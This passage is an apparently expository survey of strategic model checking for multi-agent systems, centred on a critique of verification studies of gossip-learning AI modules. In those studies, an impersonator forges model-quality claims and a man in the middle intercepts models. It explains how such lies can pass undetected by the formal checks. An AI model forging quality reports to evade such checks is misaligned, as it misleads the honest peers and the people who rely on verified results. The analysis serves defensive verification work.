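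Which agents are in C also matters. Alur and colleagues point out that a system can maintain a property only if no component can violate it alone, but that this is not sufficient. If a dangerous action needs two keys, for example, the two key holders can force it together even though neither can alone. Checking each agent separately therefore does not show that the system withstands an attacker who controls two of them.

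### When neither side can be sure of winning

Even when an attacker cannot force harm, the honest agents may be unable to prevent it. Suppose a guard can watch one of two channels, left or right, and an attacker sends something harmful through one of them, with neither knowing the other's choice beforehand. The guard blocks the attack if they choose the same channel, and otherwise it succeeds.

The guard can't guarantee safety, because the attacker might use the channel the guard isn't watching, and the attacker can't guarantee harm, because the guard might be watching the channel it uses. So "the attacker cannot force harm" is true, but "the honest agents can prevent harm" is false. Alur and colleagues use a two-player game with the same structure to show that one player may be unable to force a result that the other can't prevent.

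The gap exists because the guard and the attacker choose simultaneously. The guard could always block the attack if it saw the attacker's choice first, and the attacker would always succeed if it saw the guard's. When agents take turns and can see everything that has happened, one side or the other always has a winning strategy, so the two claims are equivalent.

Now suppose the guard tosses a fair coin before each attempt. If the attacker can't predict the coin, each attack succeeds half the time, whatever the attacker does. In ten independent attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰ = 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9%.

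*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) analyses a repeated game in which one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them. They play again after every miss. No deterministic strategy guarantees a hit, because for every fixed plan there is a way to dodge forever. If the thrower chooses a window by coin toss each time, the probability of a hit is one half in every round, and the probability of an eventual hit is 1. An attacker who can keep trying is in the thrower's position, so harm is practically certain even though "the attacker cannot force harm" is still true in ATL.

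For this reason, de Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty. A player wins *surely* if every run reaches the target, *almost surely* if the probability of reaching it is 1, and *limit-surely* if the player can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. A player who can win surely can do so within a fixed number of rounds. If the player can win only almost surely, there is no such limit, but the expected number of rounds is finite (two in the snowball game).

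Another snowball game shows how winning limit-surely differs from winning almost surely. A player hides behind a hill and wants to run home, while the opponent has a single snowball and can throw it at any time. If the player runs with a small probability *p* in each round, the throw coincides with the run with probability at most *p*, so the player gets home with probability at least 1 − *p*. A smaller *p* is safer but takes longer, and no strategy achieves a probability of exactly 1. A patient attacker is in much the same position when a defence works only once.

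Probabilities can also close the gap between the two claims. In a single attempt, the guard can block the attack with probability one half, and the attacker can succeed with the same probability. These two probabilities must add up to 1. According to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games*, in two-player games of this kind the best probability with which one player can reach a target is always 1 minus the best probability with which the other can prevent it. A single number therefore describes both the defence and the attack, and it is more informative than knowing that neither side can be certain of success.

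Random choice is harder for a decentralised group, which may not be able to act as one player. Suppose an attack can come through either of two channels, and two guards must both be on that channel to block it. They can block it half the time if they share a secret coin toss, but only a quarter of the time if each tosses a private coin, and no other private odds guarantee a better rate.

### Limits on what agents see and remember

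Strategies in basic ATL can depend on everything that has happened in the system, but real components observe and remember less. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) contrasts memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state, with memoryful ones, which use the whole history. If an agent can't tell two states apart, its strategy must choose the same action in both. Likewise, a memoryful strategy must choose the same action after any two histories that have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step.

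Agents that can see the full state don't need memory to achieve the basic goals of ATL, because if any strategy achieves such a goal, a memoryless one does too. With partial information, an attacker may need memory to succeed. Suppose a lock opens when an attacker sends code 1 followed by code 2, and gives no sign of progress. A memoryless attacker always sends the same code and never gets in, but an attacker who can remember one bit succeeds in two steps.

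The form of the memory matters as well as the amount. Berthon and colleagues give an example in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* in which an agent sees a blue or a red state, waits for an unknown time, and then has to choose the matching colour. A strategy that uses only the last *k* observations fails for every *k*, because the wait may be longer than *k* steps. A machine with two internal states can record the colour and always choose correctly. A search limited to strategies that use the last thousand observations could therefore miss an attack that needs only one bit of memory.

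Malvone considers memoryless strategies too weak to describe what agents can do and memoryful ones too strong. A *natural strategy* falls between the two. It is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. Analysts can limit the total number of symbols in the conditions and check whether an attack within that limit exists. If none does, an attack that exceeds the limit might still work. Accepting some such limit is practical because no algorithm can decide every ATL formula when agents have partial information and unlimited memory.

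Limits on what agents see and remember affect the two claims about strategies in opposite ways. The cautious assumption when proving that honest agents can prevent harm is that they see and remember little, because a strategy that works under those limits still works when they know more. The cautious assumption when proving that the attacker cannot force harm is that the attacker sees and remembers a lot, because the result covers only attackers who are at least as limited as the modeled one.

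The rules about what agents can observe may also exclude some attacks. When Alur and colleagues add partial information to ATL, they allow a goal only if every member of the group can observe the facts it refers to. They reason that it makes no sense to require an agent to reach a state it can't recognise. This restriction is sensible for a controller but less so for an attacker, who can ruin a learned model on another machine without seeing the result.

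### Resistance by degrees

Most guarantees of resistance have the form "if the assumptions hold, so does the goal". In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever the assumptions are false, so even a small violation of them can make the guarantee almost useless.

Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, illustrate the problem with an electricity grid. The utility companies have a strategy that keeps the grid stable as long as every consumer stays within an agreed limit. If one consumer exceeds the limit once, the assumption that all consumers comply is false, and the formula is satisfied whatever the companies do, even if they let the grid fail permanently.

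Their alternative, Robust ATL, replaces true and false with five values for a statement of the form "*p* always holds":

| Value | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | *p* holds at every step |
| 0111 | *p* fails at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | *p* holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | *p* holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | *p* never holds |

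The value of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is the highest value that the group can enforce for ψ. An implication is fully true if the goal's value is at least as high as the assumption's, and otherwise it has the goal's value. So when the grid formula is fully true, the grid can be unstable only finitely often if consumers exceed their limits only finitely often, and it must be stable infinitely often if consumers stay within their limits infinitely often. Murano and colleagues show that using five values does not put model checking in a higher complexity class than for ordinary ATL.

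The same idea could apply to the assumption that at most *f* agents are compromised. An ordinary proof gives no guarantee once *f* + 1 agents are compromised. In Robust ATL, if the number rises above *f* but eventually stays at or below it, the assumption has the value 0111, and the goal may fail only finitely many times. If the number stays above *f* permanently, the assumption has a value of at most 0001, and the goal needs to hold only once.

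These values measure how often a condition fails over an infinite run, not how badly it fails or how many agents are involved. A grid that is unstable for its first ten years and stable afterwards gets the value 0111, and so does one that is unstable for only one second. If the harm is irreversible, any value below 1111 is a failure. Robust ATL is therefore better suited to services that degrade and recover than to protecting secrets or preventing physical damage.

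Berthon and colleagues consider a different kind of violation, in which the probabilities in a formal model, which engineers usually estimate from data, are wrong. They call a strategy robust if it achieves its goal with the required probability even when the true probabilities differ somewhat from the estimates. They use a version of ATL with thresholds, where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.5 ψ means that group A has a strategy that makes ψ true with probability at least 0.5, whatever the others do.

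In the main example, two companies share a river, and at each step each company either treats its wastewater or discharges it untreated. If the water quality is normal and both treat their waste, the quality becomes high. If only one does, it becomes high or low with equal probability. A single company can therefore guarantee high quality at the next step with probability 0.5. If every probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, that chance could be as low as 0.45, so a single company can no longer guarantee 0.5. The two companies together can still guarantee high quality with probability 0.95.

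Errors in estimated transition probabilities affect claims of certainty more than claims about probability. The analysis allows a transition with an estimated probability of 0 to have a true probability of up to 0.05, so a state that seemed unreachable may be reachable. An arbitrarily small error can therefore invalidate a proof that harm is impossible, while a proof that harm is unlikely may only need a slightly weaker threshold.

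Small errors can also add up over a long run. If a system stays safe at each step with probability 0.99, its probability of surviving 100 steps is about 0.37, but if the true per-step figure is 0.98, it is only about 0.13. A strategy that is robust for one step may be far from robust for a hundred, so verification has to cover the whole period that matters.

Knowing how the errors are related can give a stronger guarantee. In another version of the river example, a single unknown *x* between 0 and 0.25 changes two probabilities. When only one company treats its waste, the chance of moving from normal to high quality is 0.5 + *x*, and the chance of staying high is 0.75 − *x*. The company can then guarantee high quality after two steps with probability (0.5 + *x*)(0.75 − *x*), which is at least 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary separately over the same ranges, the guarantee would be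 only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The guarantee also depends on whether the agents choose their strategy before or after they learn the true probabilities. Suppose that two channels each seem to work half the time, but one actually works with probability 0.55 and the other with 0.45. Agents who know which channel is better can use it and succeed with probability 0.55. Agents who don't know can guarantee only 0.45 if they always use the same channel. In their formal definition, Berthon and colleagues check the formula separately for each possible set of probabilities, which would allow the strategy to change from one set to another. In their proof of the basic case, they fix one strategy first and then test it against every possible error. The second approach gives a more useful guarantee, since agents in a real system seldom know the true probabilities.

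Thresholds can also apply to an attacker. In one of their formulas, attacker *a* has no strategy for gaining unauthorised access with probability 0.2 or more, and a robust check establishes whether this remains true if the estimated chances of success or detection are wrong. Any claim that no attack exists depends on which attackers the check includes. Several of their results cover only deterministic strategies with bounded memory for the group inside the brackets, although the result for the most general kind of error also allows random ones. In the guard example, an attacker who tosses a coin succeeds half the time, but a check limited to deterministic attackers would put the attack below the 0.2 threshold because none of them can guarantee any chance of success.

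## The studied case: AI modules that train and share models

Two studies applied these methods to AI modules that train and share learned models. In 2023, Kurpiewski and colleagues checked what an attacker can enforce against such modules. In 2024, Jamroga and colleagues checked larger and more varied systems for properties that must hold on every path. Both formal models are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so changes how several of the verdicts should be interpreted.

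### Social Explainable AI

Researchers on Social Explainable AI call each module a Personal AI Valet. It learns from one user's data, and its model should suit that user, be explainable, and take account of quantitative descriptions of how people behave individually and socially. The valets then interact to build a shared model or make decisions together.

Current versions use gossip learning, in which modules exchange learned models instead of pooling their data. An existing simulator measures how well modules learn this way. Kurpiewski and colleagues instead studied what happens when a module misbehaves, which earlier research on Social Explainable AI had largely ignored. They describe their results as preliminary.

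### How an honest module trains and shares

An honest module goes through three phases: gathering data, training and sharing. It can gather up to two units of data. When it stops, it grades its data as 1 (incomplete) if it has no units, 2 (complete) if it has one, or 3 (excessive) if it has two.

Training uses a counter that starts at 0. Each round adds the data grade to the counter, and the module can do another round while the counter is below 2. The learned model's quality is a whole number from 0 to 2, and it changes when training stops. If the counter is 1, the model is properly trained and its quality rises by one point. Quality falls by one point if the model is undertrained (the counter is 0) or overtrained (the counter is 2 or more).

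The study explains that too little data may call for more training, while too much can easily lead to overtraining. The rules as printed work differently:

| Units gathered | Data grade | Counter after one round | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (incomplete) | 1 | Gains a point |
| 1 | 2 (complete) | 2 | Loses a point |
| 2 | 3 (excessive) | 3 | Loses a point |

A module therefore improves only if it gathers no data and trains exactly once. This is presumably a mistake, but the doctoral thesis *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) repeats the rules. Modules can still reach every level of quality, because after sharing they may return to training and gain another point. The mistake shows that the number is only loosely connected to real learning.

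In the sharing phase, modules pass learned models around the ring. If every module tried to send before receiving, they could all be left waiting for each other. To avoid this, even-numbered modules send first and odd-numbered modules receive first. In a ring of three, module 2 sends to module 3, which sends to module 1, which sends to module 2. A good learned model that starts at module 2 can therefore reach every module in one round.

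The study describes merging inconsistently. In its text, a receiver that accepts a learned model ends up with the higher of the two qualities, but a comment in the code describes the result as an average. The code itself sets the receiver's quality to the sender's, preceded by a percent sign that the study does not explain. The maximum is the most likely rule, since the text of the thesis also gives it. That rule would also explain why the code has no event for rejecting a learned model, because the receiver would keep its own quality whenever the sender's was lower.

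The rules don't require an honest module to do any of this well. It can skip gathering and training and go straight to sharing, with a quality of 0.

### The two attackers in the code

The impersonator repeatedly sets its quality to 0, 1 or 2, sends a learned model of that quality to the next module, and receives one from the previous module. The model it receives doesn't affect its own quality. Once it has set its quality, sending is the only event available to it, so it can misrepresent its quality but can't withhold a model.

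The man in the middle, by contrast, can't invent a number, but it can choose when to intercept a learned model and where to send it. Its code doesn't force it to pass the model on, so it could leave a module waiting for one that never arrives, at least if the module has no other way to receive it.

### Checking what the attacker can enforce

Kurpiewski and colleagues checked two formulas for each attacker, where *I* is the intruder and *k* is a level of quality:

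- φ₁ = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → every module's quality is at most *k*)
- φ₂ = ⟨⟨I⟩⟩G(shared → at least one module's quality is at most *k*)

They explain φ₁ as the intruder's ability to keep every honest module from exceeding quality *k*, and φ₂ as its ability to do this to at least one module. If either formula is true, the system is vulnerable to the intruder.

They used STV (short for StraTegic Verifier), a model checker that looks for memoryless strategies and stores every global state and transition explicitly in memory. The computations ran on a server with 991 GB of memory, with a limit of eight hours:

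| Attacker | Agents | Global states | Transitions | Seconds to build | Seconds for φ₁ | Seconds for φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonator | 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| | 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 28 | 151 | 202 |
| | 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 1,284 | 5,061 | 5,102 |
| | 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 7,845 | 25,828 | 25,916 |
| Man in the middle | 3 | 23,966 | 67,666 | 12 | 21 | 33 |
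| | 4 | 4,798,302 | 20,257,664 | 875 | 3,810 | 3,882 |
| | 5 | 71,529,973 | 503,249,452 | 5,688 | 19,074 | 20,103 |

With six agents, the computation timed out for both attackers. In every system that STV could check, φ₁ was false and φ₂ was true.

### Fixpoint approximation

Finding such strategies is hard because the attacker sees only part of the system. If it could see everything, a checker could use the marking method from ordinary model checking, except that it would mark a state if the attacker had a move that was certain to lead to a marked state. (For a goal of the form "always", it works the other way round and removes states from which the attacker can't stay safe.)

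When the attacker has only partial information, the marking method can combine choices that the attacker could never make together. Suppose two global states look the same to the man in the middle, but to succeed it has to send a poor learned model to module 1 in one state and to module 2 in the other. The marking method handles each state separately and finds a good move in both. A real strategy has to make the same choice in both states, so it fails in one of them.

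*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) avoids an exact search by calculating two estimates. The upper estimate assumes the attacker can see everything. If even that attacker has no strategy, one who sees less has none either, so the formula is false. The lower estimate marks states more strictly, treating moves among states that look alike as part of a single step rather than judging each state separately. This can understate what a group of agents can do but never overstate it, so if the lower estimate is true, the formula is true.

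When the two estimates agree, their shared value is the answer. If the lower one is false and the upper one is true, the answer remains unknown. Kurpiewski's thesis gives examples of both outcomes from a study of Selene, an electronic voting protocol, in which a coercer tries to find out whether voters have disobeyed. For one formula and a system of 16,777 states, the estimates disagreed, and an exact checker took 249 seconds to find that the formula was true. For another formula and a system of 331,441 states, both estimates were false. Computing them took under half a minute, while the exact checker hadn't finished after two hours.

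For the AI modules, the estimates agreed every time. The method returned "false" for φ₁, which it can do only when the upper estimate is false, so even an attacker who could see the entire ring would have no strategy for φ₁. Since memory doesn't help an attacker with full information to achieve a goal of this kind, the verdict also covers attackers who remember everything. It doesn't cover attackers who can use events that the formal model leaves out.

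### What the verdicts mean

The published study concludes from φ₂ that both attacks can prevent some modules from reaching good quality, and from φ₁ that the intruder "cannot disrupt all PAIVs, even with its best attack" (PAIVs are the valets). An earlier preprint drew nearly the same conclusions from the opposite formulas. It inferred from φ₁ being false that some modules can be harmed, and from φ₂ being true that the design guarantees at least one good valet. The second inference doesn't hold, because φ₂ describes something the attacker can achieve.

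The published conclusions still depend on three details that the study does not define: the value of *k*, when *shared* is true, and which modules the formulas cover. The results imply that *k* must be 0 or 1, because quality always stays between 0 and 2. If *k* were 2 or more, φ₁ would be true. If *k* were negative, φ₂ could hold only if *shared* were never true, and then φ₁ would hold as well.

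The smallest system with an impersonator helps show which modules the formulas cover. It has two agents and 886 global states. Under the printed rules, and assuming that every variable starts at 0, an honest module can be in 36 different local states before it first shares: 1 at the start, 3 while gathering, 4 when its data are ready, 8 while training, 8 just after training and 12 when ready to share. Two honest modules could be in any combination of these, which would give at least 36 × 36 = 1,296 global states. That is more than 886, so the system must consist of one honest module and the impersonator.

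The formulas most likely count the impersonator as well as the honest modules, as the numbering of the modules from 1 to *n* suggests. If they covered only honest modules, "every module" and "at least one module" would mean the same thing in this system, and φ₁ and φ₂ would have the same verdict. But STV found φ₁ false and φ₂ true.

In that case, φ₂ is trivially true. The impersonator can set its own quality to 0 every time, so at least one module always has a quality of at most *k*, even if every honest module has reached 2. The verdict would then be no evidence that an impersonator harms other modules.

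The result for the man in the middle is less clear. If φ₂ counts this attacker's stored number as a quality, the attacker can satisfy the formula by never intercepting anything. If φ₂ covers only the honest modules, the verdict shows harm, but the harm can't come from sending poor learned models. Under the maximum rule, receiving a lower number changes nothing, and every honest module could reach 2 by training properly in two successive rounds. For the harm to occur, either the attacker would have to stop a module from reaching 2, perhaps by withholding something the module is waiting for, or *shared* would have to exclude the later rounds.

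The verdict on φ₁ doesn't have this problem, because it is the same whether or not we count an impersonator that can always choose 0. The verdict means that whatever strategy the intruder follows, some honest module exceeds *k* in at least one run. This is hardly surprising under the maximum rule, since an honest module that has trained successfully can't lose quality by receiving a worse model.

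One good run does not guarantee a good module in every run. In other runs, every honest module may skip training and share a quality of 0, so no module exceeds *k* even without an attack. Kurpiewski similarly warns that Selene may not always be able to defend itself, even if no single strategy works for the coercer in all circumstances.

Two further checks would have made the results easier to interpret. The first is to test φ₂ without an attacker, by asking whether at least one module stays at or below *k* on every path when all modules are honest. If so, the attack isn't the cause. The second is whether the honest modules have a strategy that gets at least one of them above *k* whatever the intruder does. This is the positive claim that the preprint came closest to making. Kurpiewski and colleagues mention in their introduction that one could study the good modules' strategies, but their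 experiments cover only the intruder's.

### From strategies to every path

Later work on the same modules uses UPPAAL, an established model checker that handles larger systems than STV but can check only temporal properties, not what a group can enforce. In *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) worked around this by choosing the attacker's strategy in advance. Their impersonator always shares a learned model of the lowest quality. They checked whether, at every point on every path, at least one module either hasn't finished or has a quality below 2.

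If such a formula is true, the chosen strategy is a successful attack, but if it is false, another strategy might still succeed. The formula leaves out the impersonated module, so the attacker can't satisfy it with its own low quality. However, a module that is still busy counts in the attacker's favour. Jamroga and Kim used the example to demonstrate a tool for reducing formal models, and report how long the checks took but not whether the formula was true.

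The 2024 study by Jamroga and colleagues gives up strategies and checks ordinary temporal properties in a wider range of systems. It combines three network layouts, three attacker settings and three merge rules, which makes 27 families of formal models, each of which can have any number of modules. The attacker is an impersonator, a man in the middle or absent. A receiver's new quality is the minimum, average or maximum of its own and the sender's. The layouts are:

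- a ring, as before
- a binary tree, in which learned models travel from the root down to the leaves
- a reversed cascade, in which each module receives from all lower-numbered modules and then sends to all higher-numbered ones

The study checks three properties. In the table, *trained* means that every honest module's latest training was successful:

| Property | Formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
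| The system never gets stuck | AG AF(some module is waiting) | True, except in some systems with one module |
| Quality eventually improves | AF(average quality > 0) | False in every system |
| Quality improves if training succeeds | AG(trained → AF(trained → average quality > 0)) | Apparently true, except in some systems with one module |

The "apparently" is there because the study contradicts itself. According to one paragraph, the first and second properties failed only in systems with a single module, but according to the next, the second property failed in all the cases studied. In the earlier paragraph, "second" is probably a mistake for "third", which would fit the rest of the discussion. The formula for the first property also seems to contain a misprint. It begins with "false implies", which would make it true of any system, so the formula that failed in some cases must have been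 different.

**Why average quality need not improve.** The second property fails even without an attacker, because modules are allowed to skip training. All the modules start with a quality of 0. If they all skip training, they share models of quality 0, and the minimum, average and maximum of 0 and 0 are all 0. The modules can then wait forever without improving. The same run is possible with an attacker, since the man in the middle may do nothing and the impersonator may also send 0. The failure is therefore not evidence about resistance to attack.

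Jamroga and colleagues ruled out another possible explanation. UPPAAL normally counts runs that stop partway even though further steps are possible, and such a run would violate almost any "eventually" property. They added timing conditions to exclude these runs.

**Why successful training gives such good results.** The third property ignores runs in which modules train badly, which is meant to make it fairer. But if quality and training status change together, as they do in the 2023 code, the property is true almost by definition. When the last honest module finishes training successfully, its quality is at least 1, so the average is above 0 at that moment. Sharing might then reduce every honest module to 0, for example if an impersonator sends 0 and the modules take the minimum. But the formula excludes runs in which modules stay in the waiting state forever, so every module eventually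 trains again. Either that training fails and the condition no longer applies, or it succeeds and the average rises above 0 again. The property can therefore hold even if the attacker ruins the result of every exchange.

The exceptions with one module are also simple to explain. If an impersonator replaces the only module, no honest module remains to reach the waiting state or raise the average quality. The first property also fails for a tree with a single module, perhaps because the root has no children to send to.

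The first property is weak in another way. It requires only that some module keeps reaching the waiting state, so the others could be stuck forever. Jamroga and colleagues leave starvation-freeness, which they describe as a much stronger requirement, for later work.

### May- and must-abstraction

Even in UPPAAL, the original formal models became too large with five modules. Jamroga and colleagues reduced them with EasyAbstract4Uppaal, a tool that removes variables chosen by the user. The tool works on the description of each agent, so it never has to build the full set of global states, which doesn't fit in memory.

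*Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) sets out the method. The tool first estimates which values the removed variable could have at each location in an agent's description. It then replaces every transition that uses the variable with a copy for each of these values. For example, suppose the training counter in the 2023 rules could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 when a module stops training. Once the tool removes the counter, the module has a transition for each case, so it can gain or lose a point however much it has trained.

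This gives a *may-abstraction*, which includes everything the original system can do and possibly more. A property that holds on every path of the abstraction also holds in the original, but a failure is inconclusive.

A *must-abstraction*, by contrast, uses only values that the variable can definitely have, so it may omit some of the original system's runs but adds none. If a property of the same kind fails in the must-abstraction, it also fails in the original. If it holds, the original may still violate it in one of the omitted runs. The original system's behavior lies between the two abstractions, much as the attacker's abilities lie between the two estimates in STV.

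For a ring of four honest modules that merge by average, the original formal model has 25,216,704 states and takes 213 seconds to check. Removing the data grade and the training status reduces it to 4,851 states. Removing the amount of data and the training counter as well leaves 1,995 states. UPPAAL checks either reduced model almost instantly. With the first reduction, it could handle up to eight modules, and with the second, up to nine.

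These figures are for the third property, which refers to training status, even though both reductions remove training status. The researchers must have expressed the condition some other way in the smaller formal models, but they don't explain how.

Removing more variables is not always better. The larger reduction did not show whether the system can get stuck, although the smaller one did. Jamroga and Kim stress that a result's usefulness depends on what the user removes, and they recommend that the user be an expert in the application. Removing the wrong variables may not even save time. In a study of voting, *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that some abstractions nearly doubled the number of agents that fitted in memory, while removing the variables *tally* and *freq* did not help at all.

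Abstraction preserves only what the original formal model contains. If the quality variable in that model does not represent the harm, a correct abstraction will not represent it either.

### Real quality and claimed quality

To see whether the formal models capture the harm that a forged quality can do, suppose that an honest module has a quality of 1 and receives a worthless learned model from an impersonator. The table shows the receiver's new quality if the impersonator claims 2 and if it admits to 0:

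| Merge rule | Impersonator claims 2 | Impersonator admits to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

(Whole-number arithmetic would round the averages down to 1 and 0.)

If the impersonator lies about the quality of its learned model, the receiver's number never falls, and under the maximum rule it rises to the best possible value. This counts as an improvement in the formal model, even though the receiver has merged its learned model with a worthless one. The impersonator can lower the number only by honestly reporting its learned model's poor quality, and even that has no effect under the maximum rule.

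A module's quality variable therefore starts as a measure of its own training, but after a merge it may reflect only what another module claimed. Because there is no separate record of real quality, no formula about this variable can detect a successful deception. This also affects the claim that the intruder can't disrupt every valet "even with its best attack". The best attack on real learned models might be to claim 2 every time, which is one of the worst ways to satisfy φ₁.

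Separate variables for real and claimed quality, the remedy suggested earlier for poisoned data, would help here too. In the example, the receiver's claimed quality would rise from 1 to 2 under the maximum rule. Its real quality would need a different rule, because accepting a worthless learned model doesn't give the receiver the better of the two. If real quality were the average, for instance, it would fall from 1 to 0.5. Honest modules would use claimed quality to decide what to accept, and the formulas would refer to real quality. The verdict on φ₁ might then change, because the impersonator could lower real quality while appearing to raise it.

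The formal model would still need a justified rule for how merging affects real quality. Two learned models may each be good for their own users but poor when combined, or each may have strengths the other lacks. A single number for real quality can't distinguish these cases, but with it the formal model would at least no longer treat every lie as a benefit.

### Trust topologies

A module could also accept or reject a model based on its sender instead of its claimed quality. Jamroga, Kurpiewski and colleagues proposed this in *Trust topologies in verification of social explainable AI* (2023). A trust topology is a directed graph that shows which modules accept learned models from which others. If module 3 doesn't trust module 2, it rejects whatever module 2 sends, even if the claimed quality is 2.

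The proposal keeps the ring, the impersonator and the man in the middle, and its goal is to find out how trust relations affect the verification results. *Trust Topologies in Verification of Social Explainable AI*, a set of slides by Kurpiewski from November 2023, adds an example with three modules and a plan to check such systems in STV and by simulation. Neither the proposal nor the slides report any results. Kurpiewski's 2025 thesis repeats the original figures for Social Explainable AI and adds none for trust topologies.

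A ring would limit what trust can achieve, because each module receives from only one other and would get no help if it distrusted that neighbour. Trust can also let a bad learned model in indirectly. Suppose module 2 is an impersonator, module 3 trusts it, and module 1 trusts only module 3. Module 3 accepts the forged learned model, merges it with its own and sends the result to module 1, which accepts it because it comes from an honest neighbour.

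## Proving resistance for any number of agents

A property proved for four agents may fail for five. If four trains share the tunnel from the earlier example and all start waiting, one must enter first, so the formula AF(tunnel₁ ∨ tunnel₂ ∨ tunnel₃ ∨ tunnel₄) is true. With a fifth train, the same formula is false, because the fifth can enter, leave and return forever while the other four wait.

Resistance to attack can disappear as a group grows. Suppose that honest agents send only true reports and accept a report once two other agents have sent it, and that up to a quarter of the group may be compromised. A group of four to seven has at most one compromised agent, which can't supply both messages. A group of eight may have two, which together can make every honest agent accept a false report. Checking every group size up to seven would not reveal this failure.

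### Four nodes of a blockchain

Much of the work on this problem concerns consensus protocols, in which agents must agree on one value even though some may be compromised. Blockchains depend on these protocols because the computers (nodes) that keep copies of the record must agree on each new block. In the Algorand blockchain, a private lottery picks a new committee for each step. The members vote 0 to add the proposed block or 1 to add an empty one. The design assumes that honest participants hold at least two thirds of the currency.

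*Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) models the voting with four nodes. Each node has a 75% chance of a seat on the committee, and two votes are enough for a decision. Malicious nodes can agree on a boycott and then vote 1 whatever happens. The paper compares a version of the system without the boycott to one where the boycott can happen hidden from an observer. If an observer couldn't tell the two versions apart, the malicious nodes would have no influence. With two malicious nodes, the versions differed, and the boycott could force an empty block.

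The other reported check used four honest nodes and found no difference. It could not have found one, because a system without malicious nodes has no boycott to remove or hide.

Esposito and colleagues also conclude that malicious nodes can't cause honest ones to commit conflicting blocks. But in their formal model, all the nodes commit in a single shared event, so they can't commit different blocks even if the protocol is faulty. Votes are shared events too, so a malicious node can't send 1 to one node and 0 to another, as a Byzantine agent could.

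Four nodes are also too few to locate the limit, which in theory is a third of the group, because one malicious node is 25% and two are 50%. Larger groups quickly become impractical to check. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich, 2026) surveyed more than 20 verified consensus protocols and found that checkers that list every state typically run out of resources between 4 and 10 nodes. On the TetraBFT protocol, one such checker failed with four nodes, one of them Byzantine. Checkers that represent whole sets of states as formulas can handle about ten nodes.

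### What strategic checks cost

Requirements about what a group can enforce are harder still to check. The computation needed depends on what the agents see and remember, and on how the user describes the system. A user can list every global state and transition, or can write a compact description with variables and rules for changing them. Twenty true-or-false variables can describe 1,048,576 states. Many practical tools take compact descriptions as input, so a method that is fast for the size of the full list of states may be very slow for the size of the description the user wrote.

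*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of input for strategies without memory. The table shows the worst-case complexity of checking an ATL formula, and its last row covers the undecidable case mentioned earlier.

| What the group sees and remembers | Every state listed | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
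| The full state | Polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| Part of the state, no memory | Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
| Part of the state, unlimited memory | Undecidable | Undecidable |

With full information, the marking method runs in time polynomial in the number of states. The number of states can be exponential in the length of a compact description, which is why the first row lists EXP.

With partial information and no memory, the checker has to find a strategy that makes the same choice in states that look alike to the agent. If the states are listed, testing a proposed strategy is quick, but finding one may not be. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers can be tested in polynomial time, and Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also use a perfect solver for NP problems. P^NEXP is defined the same way but with a far more powerful solver,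 which handles problems whose proposed answers may be exponentially long and take exponential time to test. Strategies can be exponentially long too. An agent that sees twenty true-or-false variables needs an instruction for each of 1,048,576 observations, and with two actions it has 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible strategies.

The P^NEXP entry is He and colleagues' own result. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in its class, so no tool that accepts compact descriptions could be fast on all of them, even if P equalled NP. Tools can still do well on particular systems, especially regular ones. But a user whose check doesn't finish can't count on a better general algorithm, and will have to approximate, as STV does, or restrict the kind of system they check.

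The result corrects a 2015 paper that had called the problem NEXP-complete, but this makes little practical difference because either classification rules out a fast general method. A more useful finding is that ATL* is in the same complexity class as ATL when descriptions are compact, although it is harder to check when the states are listed. Specifying that honest agents must both prevent harm and finish their work requires ATL*, so with compact descriptions, checking the combined requirement is no harder in the worst case than checking either part alone.

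The results cover two ways of interpreting ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ under partial information. The objective reading requires the group's strategy to succeed from the actual state, while the subjective reading requires it to succeed from every state that members of the group consider possible. The objective reading is the cautious choice for modelling an attacker, because an attack that works by luck still does harm. Honest agents need the subjective reading, because under the objective one they could have a winning strategy without being able to tell that it wins.

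### Covering every size at once

Parameterised verification looks for a proof that covers every possible number of agents, *n*. No algorithm can do this for all systems, as *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (John, Konnov and colleagues, 2012) explains. One agent can act as the control unit of a simple computer while each of the others stores one unit of its memory, so a larger group can simulate a longer computation. The property "the computer has not halted" then holds for every *n* only if the computer runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

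Restricted systems are easier to verify. Some have a cutoff, which is a size such that if a property holds for every system up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones. For the requirement that the first two trains never meet in the tunnel, the cutoff is two trains. A third train can occupy the tunnel for a while, but this only makes the first two wait, which can't bring them together. The same reasoning fails for the requirement that one of the first two trains eventually enters the tunnel, because the wait may last forever. A cutoff therefore applies only to a particular kind of system and a particular kind of property, and someone has to prove that it is correct.

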